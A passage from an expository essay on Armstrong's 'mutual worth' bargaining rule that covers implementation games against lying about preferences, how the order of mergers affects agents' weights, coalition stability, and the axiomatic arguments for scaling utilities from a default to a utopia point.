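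He also suggests finding out what the other agent really wants, for example from its history, its reactions or, for a program, its code. An agent could refuse to trade with anyone whose preferences are hard to verify. It could also hide its own preferences, since the liar in his proof needs to know them, or deal with many agents at once, because one false report is unlikely to exploit them all. A simpler defence is for a seller to name a fixed price, which doesn't depend on what the buyer claims to want. When agents bargain repeatedly, they can punish a liar by damaging its reputation.

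### Games that test the agents' claims

In another approach from economics, an arbitrator who does not know the agents' preferences designs a game that leads them to the right outcome. The satiation lie shows why a simple game will not work. Suppose that a game leads to Plan 3 when Plan 1 is worth 50 to Ana. If Plan 1 is really worth only 30 to her, the rule requires Plan 2, but the moves that lead to Plan 3 are still an equilibrium because the alternatives to it have become no more attractive.

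Eric Maskin turned this reasoning into a general condition that a rule must satisfy if a game's Nash equilibria are to produce exactly the outcomes the rule chooses. Miyagawa (2002) proves in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions* that the relative utilitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions all violate this condition when two agents divide a good.

Games with several stages avoid this problem if we consider only subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each agent does what is best for itself at every stage, including stages the game never reaches. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, conclude that such games can implement almost any rule in settings with at least one private good. But their general method is unwieldy because, according to Peitler, it requires every player to report the entire utility function of every other player.

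Miyagawa's game for two agents asks only for numbers and outcomes. For the relative utilitarian solution, it works as follows:

1. The first agent announces two probabilities, one for each agent, which add up to at least 1.
2. The second agent either keeps them or replaces them with another pair that has the same sum. If it keeps them, it moves next. Otherwise, the first agent does.
3. The agent whose turn it is can quit, in which case it gets its favourite outcome with its own probability and otherwise there is no deal. Or it can stay and propose an outcome.
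4. If it stays, the other agent can accept the proposal, or reject it and get its own favourite outcome with its own probability. Otherwise there is no deal.

In the earlier tariff negotiation, the Union's scaled gain is 1 − *t* and the country's is √*t*. Their sum is largest, at 1.25, when the tariff is 1/4, where the Union gets 0.75 and the country 0.5. Suppose the Union moves first and announces these two numbers. The country keeps them and proposes a tariff of 1/4, and the Union accepts.

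If the Union instead asks for too much by announcing 0.9 and 0.5, no tariff can provide both. The country keeps the numbers and quits, which gives it a 50 percent chance of choosing its favourite tariff, 1. The Union gets nothing either way. If the Union announces too low a sum, such as 0.6 and 0.5, the country can change the numbers to about 0.21 and 0.89, which are just feasible, and take the difference for itself. The Union therefore does best by announcing the largest sum that a tariff can provide.

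Hagiwara (2020), in *Subgame-perfect implementation of bargaining solutions*, found an error in Miyagawa's main theorem and constructed two other games that achieve its aim. The tariff example still illustrates the idea, but Miyagawa's proof does not guarantee that his game works in every case.

In Peitler's game, agents propose plans and claim a scaled gain for everyone. If all the proposals are the same, the agents carry out the plan. If there are two different proposals, they consider the one with the larger sum of claimed gains, and the agents who did not propose it decide first whether to accept it. If an agent rejects it, that agent gets a chance to choose any outcome, with a probability equal to the gain claimed for that agent. If the agent doesn't get to choose, there is no deal.

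Suppose the Union proposes a tariff of 1/4 and truthfully reports the gains as 0.75 for itself and 0.5 for the country. The country would prefer a tariff of 1/2, which gives the Union 0.5 and the country about 0.71. These gains add up to 1.21, less than the 1.25 from the Union's proposal, so the country has to exaggerate to get its own proposal tested. If it claims 0.56 for the Union, the Union rejects the proposal, because a 56 percent chance of choosing the tariff is better for it than the true gain of 0.5.

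The country could instead use the satiation lie, overstating how much a tariff of 1/2 would satisfy it, and claim 0.49 for the Union and 0.77 for itself. But if the Union accepted, the country would reject its own proposal to get a 77 percent chance of choosing a tariff of 1, which would leave the Union with nothing. The Union therefore rejects first and takes its 49 percent chance. The country gets nothing whether or not the Union gets to choose, because the Union would choose a tariff of 0.

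An honest proposal can also replace a worse one. If both sides were about to agree on a tariff of 1/2, the Union could propose 1/4 and claim gains of 0.74 and 0.49, slightly below the true ones. These add up to 1.23, which is more than 1.21, and both sides would accept the plan when tested.

All these games assume that the agents know each other's preferences and only the arbitrator doesn't. The satiation lie requires less knowledge than that. Armstrong's liar uses the same knowledge to force an outcome, but here it also lets the honest party recognise an inflated claim. If the Union did not know how much the country valued different tariffs, it could not tell whether the country would later reject its own proposal.

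The games also restrict the possible outcomes. Miyagawa assumes that no outcome is worse for either agent than no deal, and that the frontier has no straight stretches. As Peitler notes, Hagiwara's games also cover only two agents and require strictly convex feasible sets. Peitler's own game allows more agents and doesn't require lotteries, but it does require at least one relative utilitarian outcome that makes everyone better off than the default. For convenience, he assumes that each agent has a favourite outcome that leaves the others exactly at the default. None of these games implements Armstrong's original rule when it would leave someone worse off than no deal.

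The arbitrator also has to enforce the results. When a rejection leads to no deal, both sides would usually prefer to start again and agree on something. If they expect they can, inflating a claim is less risky, and the test may no longer deter it.

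## Three or more parties and the order in which they meet

The method extends to any number of agents. Each agent's utopia point is the best outcome it could get if it controlled all the others' decisions. Pivato also defines the relative utilitarian solution for any finite group.

Armstrong's guarantee that nobody loses more than they could have gained holds only for two agents. With three, two agents can reach their utopias while the third has a scaled gain of −1.9, because the three scaled gains still add up to more than zero. With *n* agents, an agent can lose up to *n* − 1 times the gap between its default and its utopia.

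With three or more parties, the weights also reflect power less well, because a powerful party's default is close to its utopia point only when the others have little to offer. Suppose a slug with one leaf meets two civilisations with a million leaves each, and each party's utility is its number of leaves. Full control would gain each civilisation 1,000,001 leaves and the slug 2,000,000, so the slug has about half the weight of a civilisation. If it met only one civilisation, it would have a millionth of the civilisation's weight.

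### Why the order can matter

Agents may meet a few at a time. In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong asks what happens if they meet at different times and rescale their utilities at each meeting. He calls this the most important route for research, and hopes it will lead to a solution that is stable for large numbers of agents who can't predict the order in which they will meet. He does not work out whether the order matters, so the following calculation is ours.

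Let *g*(*i*, *j*) be the amount that agent *i* would gain by controlling agent *j*'s decisions. We make three assumptions:

- Effects add up, so controlling two agents is worth the sum of controlling each.
- If two agents have merged, the same use of a third agent's decisions is best for both of them.
- The first merger does not change what any agent could gain from controlling another in a later meeting.

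When agents 1 and 2 meet, their gaps are *g*(1, 2) and *g*(2, 1), so agent 1's weight divided by agent 2's is *g*(2, 1)/*g*(1, 2). Similarly, agent 2's weight divided by agent 3's is *g*(3, 2)/*g*(2, 3), and agent 3's divided by agent 1's is *g*(1, 3)/*g*(3, 1). One set of weights can match all three ratios only if their product is 1, which means

*g*(2, 1) × *g*(3, 2) × *g*(1, 3) = *g*(1, 2) × *g*(2, 3) × *g*(3, 1).

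This triangle condition holds if, for example, *g*(*i*, *j*) is always the product of two numbers, one for how much *j* can do and one for how much *i* cares. It can fail if some agents have a special need for particular partners. Suppose that controlling agent 1 is worth 2 to agent 2, controlling agent 2 is worth 2 to agent 3, and every other *g* is 1. Then the left side is 4 and the right side is 1.

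If agents 1 and 2 merge first, agent 1 has twice agent 2's weight, so the merged agent maximises 2*u*₁ + *u*₂. Control over agent 3 would raise *u*₁ and *u*₂ by 1 each, which is worth 3 to the merged agent. Control over agents 1 and 2 would be worth 1 + 2 = 3 to agent 3. The two gaps are equal, so the final weights are 2:1:1. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

| Who merges first | Weights of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Percentage of the total weight |
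|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2:1:1 | 50, 25 and 25 |
| 1 and 3 | 1:1:1 | 33, 33 and 33 |
| 2 and 3 | 5:4:2 | 45, 36 and 18 |
| All three at once | 3:2:2 | 43, 29 and 29 |

Agent 1 gets its largest share by merging with agent 2 first, agent 2 by merging with agent 3, and agent 3 by merging with agent 1. So no two agents both get their largest share by merging with each other first.

If the triangle condition holds, the order of the mergers doesn't matter. Weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ then exist such that *w*ᵢ*g*(*i*, *j*) = *w*ⱼ*g*(*j*, *i*) for every pair. When the merger of agents 1 and 2 meets agent 3, its gap is *w*₁*g*(1, 3) + *w*₂*g*(2, 3). This equals *w*₃ times agent 3's gap, so agent 3 joins with weight *w*₃. The same reasoning applies whichever pair merges first.

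Even then, a single meeting of all three can give different weights. Suppose agents 1 and 2 would each gain 2 from controlling the other, and every other *g* is 1. Each pair has equal weights, so merging in any order gives 1:1:1. But if all three meet at once, the gaps are 3, 3 and 2, and the weights are 2:2:3. Agent 3 gets the most weight because it has the least to gain in total from controlling the others.

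### Exchange rates between utilities

The triangle condition also appears in work on group decisions. Baucells and Shapley (2008), in *Multiperson utility*, derive a "no arbitrage" condition from the extended Pareto rule. Under this rule, if two groups with no members in common both prefer one option to another, so does the combined group. Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions With Multiple Criteria*, compare the condition to exchange rates between currencies. Multiplying the rate between agents 1 and 2 by the rate between agents 2 and 3 should give the rate between agents 1 and 3. For example, if two units of agent 1's utility count as much as one of agent 2's, and three of agent 2's count as much as one of agent 3's, then six of agent 1's should count as much as one of agent 3's.

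In our example with weights that don't agree, agents who made separate agreements in pairs could all end up worse off:

- Agents 1 and 2 accept a change that gains agent 1 4 and costs agent 2 7, because agent 1 has twice the weight.
- Agents 2 and 3 accept a change that gains agent 2 6 and costs agent 3 11, because agent 2 has twice the weight.
- Agents 3 and 1 have equal weights, so they accept a change that gains agent 3 8 and costs agent 1 7.

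After all three changes, agent 1 has lost 3, agent 2 has lost 1 and agent 3 has lost 3.

Baucells and Sarin use the condition to reduce the number of comparisons a group has to make. A group of *n* people needs only *n* − 1 agreements between pairs, as long as the pairs connect everyone without forming a loop. Each pair has to compromise on only one question. For example, a marketing department might be willing to pay $10 million to launch a product six months earlier, and the research department only $5 million. Settling on $8 million would fix their relative weights.

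Without a loop, the agreements can't contradict each other, but the group's weights may depend on which pairs it compares. In our example, comparing agent 1 with 2 and agent 2 with 3 gives weights of 4:2:1. Comparing agent 1 with each of the others gives 2:1:2, and comparing agent 3 with each of the others gives 1:2:1. Baucells and Sarin leave open the empirical question of whether the choice of pairs systematically affects the weights. On Armstrong's scale, the choice does so whenever the triangle condition fails.

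*Coalition preferences with individual prospects* (Baucells and Samet, 2018) extends the result from pairs to larger groups that overlap. If agents 1, 2 and 3 have agreed on weights, and so have agents 3 and 4, a single list of weights works for both groups and for all four agents together. The proof requires that, for each person, there are two prospects that everyone else is indifferent between but that person is not. It also relies on the extended Pareto rule, under which two agents keep their relative weights when others join. Armstrong's method doesn't guarantee this, since agents 1 and 2 have weights of 2:1 if they meet alone but 3:2 if agent 3 is there too.

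A fixed scale for each person would avoid the problem. Dhillon (1998), in *Extended Pareto rules and relative utilitarianism*, uses the extended Pareto rule and two other axioms to argue for scaling each person's utility from 0 to 1, whoever else is in the group. A person's weight then stays the same as others join, as long as nobody also rescales the merged group's utility from 0 to 1. A later paper is titled *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, so her claim that only this rule satisfies the axioms may not hold. Shapley, in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967), instead chose everyone's scales together.

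### Joining forces and splitting up

Our calculation assumed that one use of an agent's decisions could be best for both of the others. This is false for leaves, because only one agent can have each leaf. Suppose Alice has 3 leaves, Bob has 2 and Carol has 4, and each cares only about having more leaves. The triangle condition holds, with 24 on both sides, but the order still matters. If Alice and Bob merge first, Alice has more weight and gets all 5 of their leaves. The merged agent has more leaves than Carol, so Alice gets Carol's 4 leaves too. If Carol takes part in the first meeting, she gets all 9 leaves.

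This matters for the New Republic, which Armstrong describes as a merger of countless individual preferences. Suppose it has a million citizens who each brought one leaf. If they had all met the slug at once, everyone's gap would have been a million leaves, and the slug would have had the same weight as each citizen. If the citizens instead merge first, with equal weights, the slug's leaf can add only 1 to their merged utility, while the slug could gain a million leaves from them. Each citizen then has a million times the slug's weight, although each started with one leaf, as the slug did.

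The slug would do better if it offered something that everyone could enjoy. If it could sing a song that every citizen valued as much as a leaf, the song would add a million to the Republic's merged utility. The slug would then have the same weight as a citizen, even if it met them last.

An agent can also gain by splitting itself up. Suppose Ana takes part as two agents with the same preferences, each controlling half of her decisions. Neither has anything to gain from controlling the other, so both have her original gap of 40. Ana's utility now counts twice in the sum, so Ben's weight falls from 4 times hers to twice hers. They choose Plan 2, and she gets 30 instead of 18. If she took part as four agents, they would choose Plan 1 and she would get 50.

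To prevent this, the rule could require agents with identical preferences to merge before they meet anyone else. But then a million people who want the same thing would have no more weight than one person with the same preference and the same gap. The scale does not determine whether a larger group should have more weight, so the parties have to decide that themselves.

Bargaining as a group can be a disadvantage even for agents with different preferences. In *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, Chae and Heidhues extend the Nash solution to groups that bargain as single players. They find that forming a group doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nothing can happen unless everyone agrees.

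The same can happen under Armstrong's rule. Suppose three people divide a dollar, each person's utility is the square root of their share, and nobody gets anything without a deal. If all three bargain as individuals, each gets a third. If two of them merge first, the pair's gap is √2 and the third person's is 1. Each member of the pair then gets a quarter of the dollar and the third person gets half.

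Chae and Heidhues also show that joining can benefit those who join when the bargaining is not pure. Suppose the pair in our example could get 80 cents without the third person. Their gap after merging would be only about 0.15, so each of them would get about 49 cents and the third person about 1 cent.

### Groups that would do better on their own

If some of the agents can cooperate without the rest, they may prefer to leave the deal. Treutlein calls an outcome stable if no group could make all its members better off by leaving. The core is the set of stable outcomes. He uses a three-agent example to show that the Nash solution can lie outside the core.

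Agents 1 and 2 can each add 3 to their own utility, 2.5 to both agent 1's and agent 2's, or 2 to all three agents'. Agent 3 can add either 3 to its own utility or 0.5 to each of the others'. Without a deal, each agent adds 3 to its own. The table compares this default with four alternatives.

| Arrangement | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Agents 1 and 2 cooperate without agent 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
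| Nash solution for all three | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| Mutual worth solution, all at once | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Mutual worth solution, agents 1 and 2 merge first | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

Agents 1 and 2 can help agent 3 a lot, but agent 3 can do little for them, so they lose by including it. Treutlein finds that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also unstable here and says that Armstrong's rule does not solve the problem. Our calculations for the last two rows support this. If all three meet at once, the gaps are 3, 3 and 4, and agents 1 and 2 get even less than under the Nash solution.

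If agents 1 and 2 merge first, they can gain only 1 in total from controlling agent 3, which could gain 4 from controlling them. Each of them therefore has 4 times agent 3's weight, and the rule requires agent 3 to give up 3 units of utility so that agents 1 and 2 gain 0.5 each. Agent 3 would do better to refuse. If we allow only outcomes that leave nobody below the default at the second meeting, agents 1 and 2 keep their 5 each and agent 3 gets 3, which Treutlein identifies as a stable outcome.

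Whether a stable outcome exists depends on what a group expects the others to do if it leaves. Treutlein proves that a stable outcome always exists if effects add up and a group that leaves has to allow for the worst response from outsiders. He counts only responses that could be part of an efficient compromise within some group, which rules out threats made purely to cause harm.

There may be no stable outcome if agents instead expect outsiders to act as they would in a Nash equilibrium. In another of Treutlein's examples, agents 1 and 2 each have a project that adds 5 to their own utility and, as a side effect, 5 to agent 3's. Agent 3 can add 5 for itself, so without a deal the three get 5, 5 and 15. But agents 1 and 2 could instead work on a shared project that would give them 8 each and leave agent 3 with 5. Agents 1 and 2 will not accept less than 8 each, and agent 3 will not accept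 less than 15, but no plan gives all three at least that much.

Treutlein suggests a default that allows for such cooperation among the others. Each agent's default is the best it could get if the others made whichever efficient compromise was worst for it. In this example, everyone's default is 5. There is then always a stable outcome that gives every agent at least its default, such as 8, 8 and 5 here.

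The Nash solution may still choose a different outcome. Agents 1 and 2 each have a third option, which adds 3 to both of their utilities and 6 to agent 3's. With the new default, the Nash solution mixes this option equally with the shared project, so the agents get 7, 7 and 11, and agents 1 and 2 would still do better on their own. Under Armstrong's rule, the gaps are 4, 4 and 12, and the stable outcome ties with an unstable one that gives the agents 6, 6 and 17.

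## Whether the scale can be justified

Armstrong's method counts a move from default to utopia as equally important for every agent. So far this has been a convention. Economists have used axioms to derive the sum of scaled gains, and Armstrong argued that powerful agents would refuse a scale that ignored their power. Both arguments support rules close to the mutual worth solution rather than the solution itself.

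### Six axioms

Peitler proves that only the relative utilitarian solution satisfies six axioms. He also shows that none of them is redundant, because for each axiom there is another rule that breaks it and satisfies the remaining five. The table describes these rules for two agents.

| Axiom | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this axiom |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit of randomisation | If the rule selects a plan when lotteries are impossible, it still selects that plan when they are possible. | The Nash solution |
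| Convexity | If lotteries are possible and the rule selects two plans, it also selects every lottery between them. | Choose the plan with the largest single scaled gain, and break ties by the other agent's gain. |
| Pareto optimality | The rule never selects a plan if another is better for someone and worse for nobody. | Always stay at the default. |
| Invariance | Changing the unit of an agent's utility does not change the selected plans. | Add the unscaled gains. |
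| Weak symmetry | If swapping the agents leaves the possible outcomes the same, it leaves the selected outcomes the same. | Give one agent's scaled gain a larger fixed weight. |
| Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives | If removing plans moves no utopia point and leaves some selected plans, the rule selects exactly those. | Give more weight to an agent that still gains a lot when the other is at its utopia. |

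Nash's own symmetry axiom was stronger than weak symmetry. It required equal results for both agents in any symmetric problem, which can be wasteful without lotteries. Suppose there are only two plans, one with scaled gains of 1 and 0.9 and the other with 0.9 and 1. The only equal outcome is the default, which is worse for both agents than either plan. Weak symmetry lets the rule select both plans.

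Ana and Ben's choice illustrates the proof. Peitler's theorem covers only plans that leave nobody below the default, which excludes Plans 1 and 4. Without lotteries, the gap between default and utopia point is then 20 for Ana and 9 for Ben. Plan 2 gives Ana a scaled gain of 1 and Ben 5/9, while Plan 3 gives Ana 0.4 and Ben 1.

1. Imagine a symmetric problem without lotteries. Its best plans are Plan 2 and a mirror image of it, which gives Ana 5/9 and Ben 1. In its other outcomes, at least one agent gets nothing and the other gets at most 1. Pareto optimality rules these out, and weak symmetry then requires the rule to select both of the best plans.
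2. Now allow lotteries. The rule must still select both plans, because randomisation has no benefit, and convexity adds every lottery between them. These are all the outcomes with a sum of 14/9, or about 1.56. Every other outcome has a smaller sum, and Pareto optimality rules it out.
3. Remove outcomes until only Ana and Ben's are left. Their utopia points stay the same and Plan 2 is still there. Plan 3 has a sum of only 1.4, so it was not among the selected outcomes. By weak independence, the rule selects Plan 2 alone.

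Invariance extends this argument to other problems, because we can always rescale utilities so that both gaps are 1. Weak symmetry then treats Ben's 9 points and Ana's 20 alike. Someone who thinks that Ana's 20 points matter more should therefore reject invariance. Peitler does so for utilities measured by willingness to pay. If he drops invariance and uses Nash's full independence axiom, the only rule left is the plain sum.

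Dropping weak symmetry allows different weights for different agents, but Peitler needs two more axioms to get a weighted sum of scaled gains. Continuity requires that any rejected plan would tie with the selected ones when mixed with the right chance of everyone reaching utopia. For Plan 3, that chance is 7/27, or about 26 percent. This axiom excludes rules that use one agent's interests only to break ties. Independence requires that two tied plans still tie after we mix the same chance of utopia into both, which prevents the weights from varying with how well off the agents are.

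These axioms don't determine the weights. Peitler would use weights to reflect differences in bargaining power, but not when the aim is to treat everyone fairly.

### Whether a coin toss has value

The Nash solution breaks the first axiom in Ana and Ben's case, because it selects Plan 2 only if they cannot use lotteries.

In Peitler's example, allowing lotteries changes what both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions select. Suppose two agents can reach any pair of scaled gains between 0 and 1, as long as at least one gain is 0.2 or less. Without lotteries, the Nash solution selects the two outcomes where one agent gets 1 and the other gets 0.2, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent 0.2. With lotteries, both solutions give each agent 0.6.

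The axiom is most controversial when two people want an item they cannot divide. Tossing a coin gives each an equal chance, which many people would call fair. But an arbitrator who satisfies the expected utility axioms cannot prefer the toss to both of its results. Economists have discussed this conflict since at least a 1967 paper by Diamond, and some conclude that fairness matters more than satisfying the axioms.

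Peitler replies that the toss may appeal to us for other reasons. People may care how an arbitrator decides, and so feel better about losing a public toss than about being passed over. A toss is also a natural way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. None of these is a reason for an unbiased arbitrator to prefer a secret toss.

He then supposes that using the coin carries a risk of destroying the item. If the risk is 99 percent, each person has only a 0.5 percent chance of getting it. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would still use the coin, as they would at any risk below 100 percent. The relative utilitarian solution would accept no risk. This is a good argument against sacrificing almost everything for equal chances, but someone could reasonably accept a risk of 1 percent and refuse one of 99 percent, which none of these rules would do.

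The relative utilitarian solution also lets a group's preferences change from one bargaining problem to the next. Peitler requires the group to act like a rational individual only within each problem. A rational individual who prefers Plan 3 to Plan 2 would not reverse that preference because Plan 1 had become impossible, but Ana and Ben do so on the full-control scale. The Nash solution avoids such reversals but fails the lottery test. Armstrong proposes merging the utility functions only once, which avoids both problems after the merger because the weights then stay fixed.

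### Plans below the default

Peitler's theorem does not cover Armstrong's rule, because the theorem excludes every plan that leaves someone below the default. For two agents, we can extend the proof to such plans by using full-control utopia points. The six axioms then lead to the mutual worth solution, except when no plan has a larger sum than the default.

But the axiom about randomisation is harder to accept in this setting. Suppose one plan gives two agents scaled gains of 1 and −0.5, and another gives them −0.5 and 1. If each agent can refuse a loss and lotteries are impossible, they make no deal. If they can toss a coin to choose between the plans, each expects a gain of 0.25, so both agree and both benefit from randomisation.

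The mutual worth solution satisfies the axiom because it selects the two plans even without a coin, although each plan harms someone. The extended proof therefore supports Armstrong's rule only for agents who have already given up the right to refuse a loss.

### Preferences over rules

Other economists reached the relative utilitarian solution in different ways. According to Peitler, Cao identified axioms in 1982 that the rule satisfies, but did not show that no other rule satisfies them. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution* (Baris 2018) keeps three of Nash's axioms and replaces the independence axiom with weak linearity. Peitler interprets this axiom as consistency over time. If an arbitrator plans an outcome for each bargain that might arise, the average of those outcomes should be the solution to the average bargain.

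Pivato considers an arbitrator with preferences over bargaining rules. He assumes that the arbitrator prefers one rule to another if it is better for someone in some bargain and never worse for anyone. He also assumes that mixing the same third rule into two others doesn't change which of them the arbitrator prefers, even if the mixing probability varies between bargains. Finally, he assumes that the arbitrator regards all dictatorships as equally good. A dictatorship is a rule that always gives one agent its restricted utopia and leaves everyone else at the default.

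To see how these assumptions lead to the sum, compare an outcome that gives Ana a scaled gain of 0.9 and Ben 0.5 with one that gives them 0.5 and 0.7. The second has the same expected gains as a lottery with these chances:

- 50 percent for the first outcome
- 5 percent for Ana's dictatorship
- 45 percent for Ben's dictatorship

The first outcome is better than a dictatorship. The arbitrator is indifferent between dictatorships, so it values a lottery with a 90 percent chance of Ana's and a 10 percent chance of Ben's the same as either one. The first outcome gives Ana the same 0.9 as this lottery and gives Ben more than the lottery's 0.1. The second outcome is therefore equivalent to replacing half of the first with something worse, so the arbitrator prefers the first, which has the larger sum.

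Pivato concludes that the relative utilitarian solution is the only rule that is never worse than another under preferences that satisfy his axioms. If the arbitrator can compare every pair of rules, this solution is at least as good as all the others.

Pivato adapted the argument from a 2000 paper by Segal, in which each member of society judges ways of dividing resources. He gives the judgement to a neutral arbitrator instead, because he doubts that real bargainers would regard their own dictatorship as no better than anyone else's. So the argument gives the New Republic no reason of its own to accept the rule.

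It also depends on assuming that a dictator cannot push anyone below the default. Without that limit, Ana would choose Plan 1 and Ben would choose Plan 4. An arbitrator who maximises a weighted sum and finds these two plans equally good must count Ana's difference of 44 between them as much as Ben's difference of 22, so Ben's weight is twice Ana's instead of 4 times.

Indifference between full dictatorships thus puts Ana's and Ben's utilities on the scale that Armstrong called silly, which runs from each agent's worst outcome to their best. If the slug has one leaf and the Republic has a million, that scale gives them equal weights, because either one would get every leaf as dictator.

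### Scaling from worst to best

A larger literature asks how a society should rank its options, without assuming a default. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes the usual way to scale utilities there, which sets each person's utility to zero at a bad option and one at a good option, generally the worst and best for that person. The default and utopia points are another such pair, so the arguments for using the worst and best options may also apply to them.

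Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, start from Kenneth Arrow's axioms for group decisions. Arrow required the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens weaken the axioms so that the strength of people's preferences also matters, and show that the only rule that satisfies them is to scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them. We learn how strongly Ana prefers Plan 2 to Plan 3 by comparing both with other options, so those other options can affect the group's choice between the two.

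Karni reached the same scale in 1998 by modifying Harsanyi's idea of an impartial observer. Karni and Weymark instead add one axiom to Harsanyi's theorem. The axiom applies when two people disagree about which of two lotteries is better and everybody else is indifferent. If the two preferences are equally strong, the observer must be indifferent too.

The strength of a preference is measured here by the equivalent change in a person's chance of getting their best outcome rather than their worst. Moving from Plan 2 to Plan 3 is as bad for Ana as losing 27 percentage points of that chance, and as good for Ben as gaining 18. Ana's preference is stronger, so the observer chooses Plan 2.

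Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, infer the weights from the choices of a social planner. They ask how much of one person's chance of their best outcome the planner would give up to raise another person's chance by a small amount. Three axioms, together with Harsanyi's framework, make this exchange rate 1 for every pair:

- Separability: the exchange rate between two people depends only on their own preferences. This rules out extra weight for someone whose preferences differ from everyone else's.
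- Invariance: if everyone regards an option as equivalent to some lottery over the others, changing which lottery that is does not affect the exchange rates. With enough variety in preferences, this rules out giving people less weight because the planner thinks they have bad taste.
- Anonymity: the planner treats everyone symmetrically.

The proof applies only when there are at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. Börgers and Choo, who also found the counterexample to Dhillon's theorem, do not know whether the theorem can be repaired. They present their own axioms as a possible description of how planners choose and do not claim that planners ought to choose this way.

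Armstrong's scale breaks the invariance axiom. Suppose everyone regards the default as equivalent to some lottery over the other plans, and Ana then comes to like the default better. The axiom requires her weight to stay the same, but on Armstrong's scale her gap narrows, so her weight rises. These results therefore support a scale that gives the default no special role.

### What an agent would pay

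We can also interpret a scale as the most utility an agent would give up, if it could, to move from one situation to a better one. That amount is the agent's unit. In Armstrong's method, the move is from the default to full control over every decision. Other scales correspond to other moves. In the table, an enemy is someone with exactly opposite preferences, and a random choice gives each of Ana and Ben's five outcomes an equal chance.

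| What the agent pays for | Ana's price | Ben's price | Ben's weight divided by Ana's | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full control instead of the default | 40 | 10 | 4 | Plan 3 |
| Full control instead of a random choice | 27.2 | 7.6 | 3.58 | Plan 3 |
| The better of two random outcomes instead of the worse, on average | 21.6 | 10.6 | 2.04 | Plan 2 |
| Full control instead of an enemy's control | 44 | 22 | 2 | Plan 2 |
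| A random choice instead of an enemy's control | 16.8 | 14.4 | 1.17 | Plan 1 |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution uses the same prices as Armstrong's rule, while scaling by variance and the Nash solution do not fit this pattern.

The interpretation makes it easier to see what each scale measures. It also gives some support for starting the scale at the default, since the agents are deciding whether to leave it. But nobody is offering them full control, so it is less clear why the scale should end there.

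The prices also don't show that the units are equal. Ana's price is 40 points of her own utility and Ben's is 10 of his, and we cannot compare her points with his. Karni and Weymark express the price as a probability of getting one's best outcome, which is a number without units. But on their scale, the price of moving from the worst outcome to the best is exactly 1 for everyone, however much each person has at stake.

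Prices in money would be comparable in one sense. Suppose Ana would pay $4,000 for full control, Ben would pay $2,000, and each values every dollar equally. A point of utility is then worth $100 to Ana and $200 to Ben. Weighting by these amounts gives a ratio of 2 and leads to Plan 2. Armstrong's scale treats the two prices as equal, even though Ana would pay twice as much. But a scale based on dollars would favour people who can afford to pay more.

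Many of these scales agree in the special case where two utility functions, after rescaling, have the same list of values but assign them to different options. *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (Armstrong, 2017) considers an agent that is unsure which of two such functions is its own. The agent can treat them as one utility function and instead be unsure which option leads to which consequence. This is ordinary uncertainty, so the agent can add the two functions, weighted by their probabilities.

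Cotton-Barratt suspected that the result depended on an arbitrary way of matching the options. Armstrong replied that every matching gives the same recommendation, which is to scale each utility function separately by any of the methods he had considered. We therefore cannot use the argument to choose among those methods.

His bargaining scale can give a different result from them even here. Suppose both functions assign the values 0, 5 and 10 to three plans, and the default is worth 0 on the first function and 5 on the second. The gaps between the default and the utopia point are then 10 and 5, so the second function gets twice the weight of the first, although they assign the same values in a different order.

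### What the powerful would accept

Armstrong's main objection to scaling utilities in the abstract, that the New Republic would not agree to it, does not justify his own scale. The Republic would refuse to hand over much of the galaxy, but it could accept the Nash solution and give 500.5 leaves for the slug's special leaf. The slug could refuse to give up the leaf for nothing.

The Republic might still hold out for a better price and get it. Whether that would be fair is a separate question, which philosophers have debated since R. B. Braithwaite applied game theory to fairness in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955). In his example, two musicians live in neighbouring rooms and must divide up the evenings. Each most wants to play alone, but would rather hear the other play alone than have both play at once. Matthew prefers both playing to silence, but Luke prefers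 silence.

Braithwaite gave Matthew more of the evenings because Matthew minds the noise less, which makes his threat stronger. John Rawls objected that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a principle of fairness.

Armstrong's rule is open to the same objection. Suppose playing alone is worth 10 to each man and hearing the other play alone is worth 5. Both playing at once is worth 4 to Matthew and 0 to Luke. Silence is worth 0 to Matthew and 4 to Luke. If both play when they fail to agree, the gaps between default and utopia are 6 for Matthew and 10 for Luke, and the rule gives Matthew every evening. If they stay silent instead, the gaps are reversed and Luke gets every evening.

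The Nash solution is only a little less extreme. It gives Matthew 90 percent of the evenings in the first case and Luke 90 percent in the second, though neither man's desire to play changes between the cases.

Rawls thought that bargaining theory lacked a morally acceptable starting point. Pivato says that the relative utilitarian solution in effect treats every bargainer's status quo as "morally equivalent". For the slug and the Republic, this means treating owning one leaf as morally equivalent to owning a million. Even a fair division of the gains would leave that inequality in place.

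Some advantages might deserve weight, such as resources that someone worked hard for. But the gap between an agent's default and utopia points is the same size whether the agent earned its position, inherited it or seized it, so parties who want to distinguish these cases need explicit weights.

### Equal gaps and equal welfare

Suppose Ana has a migraine and Ben has a mild headache, and they bargain over one dose of a painkiller. Neither gets it without a deal. Each person's gap between default and utopia points is the full relief the dose would bring them, so the scale gives curing the headache the same weight as curing the migraine.

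The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Griffin and the economist Amartya Sen have raised objections of this kind to scaling everyone from 0 to 1. People may differ in how good or bad their lives can be, so equal ranges need not mean equal welfare. Hausman nevertheless thought that this scale was the best way to compare how far people's preferences are satisfied, so he concluded that welfare must be something other than preference satisfaction.

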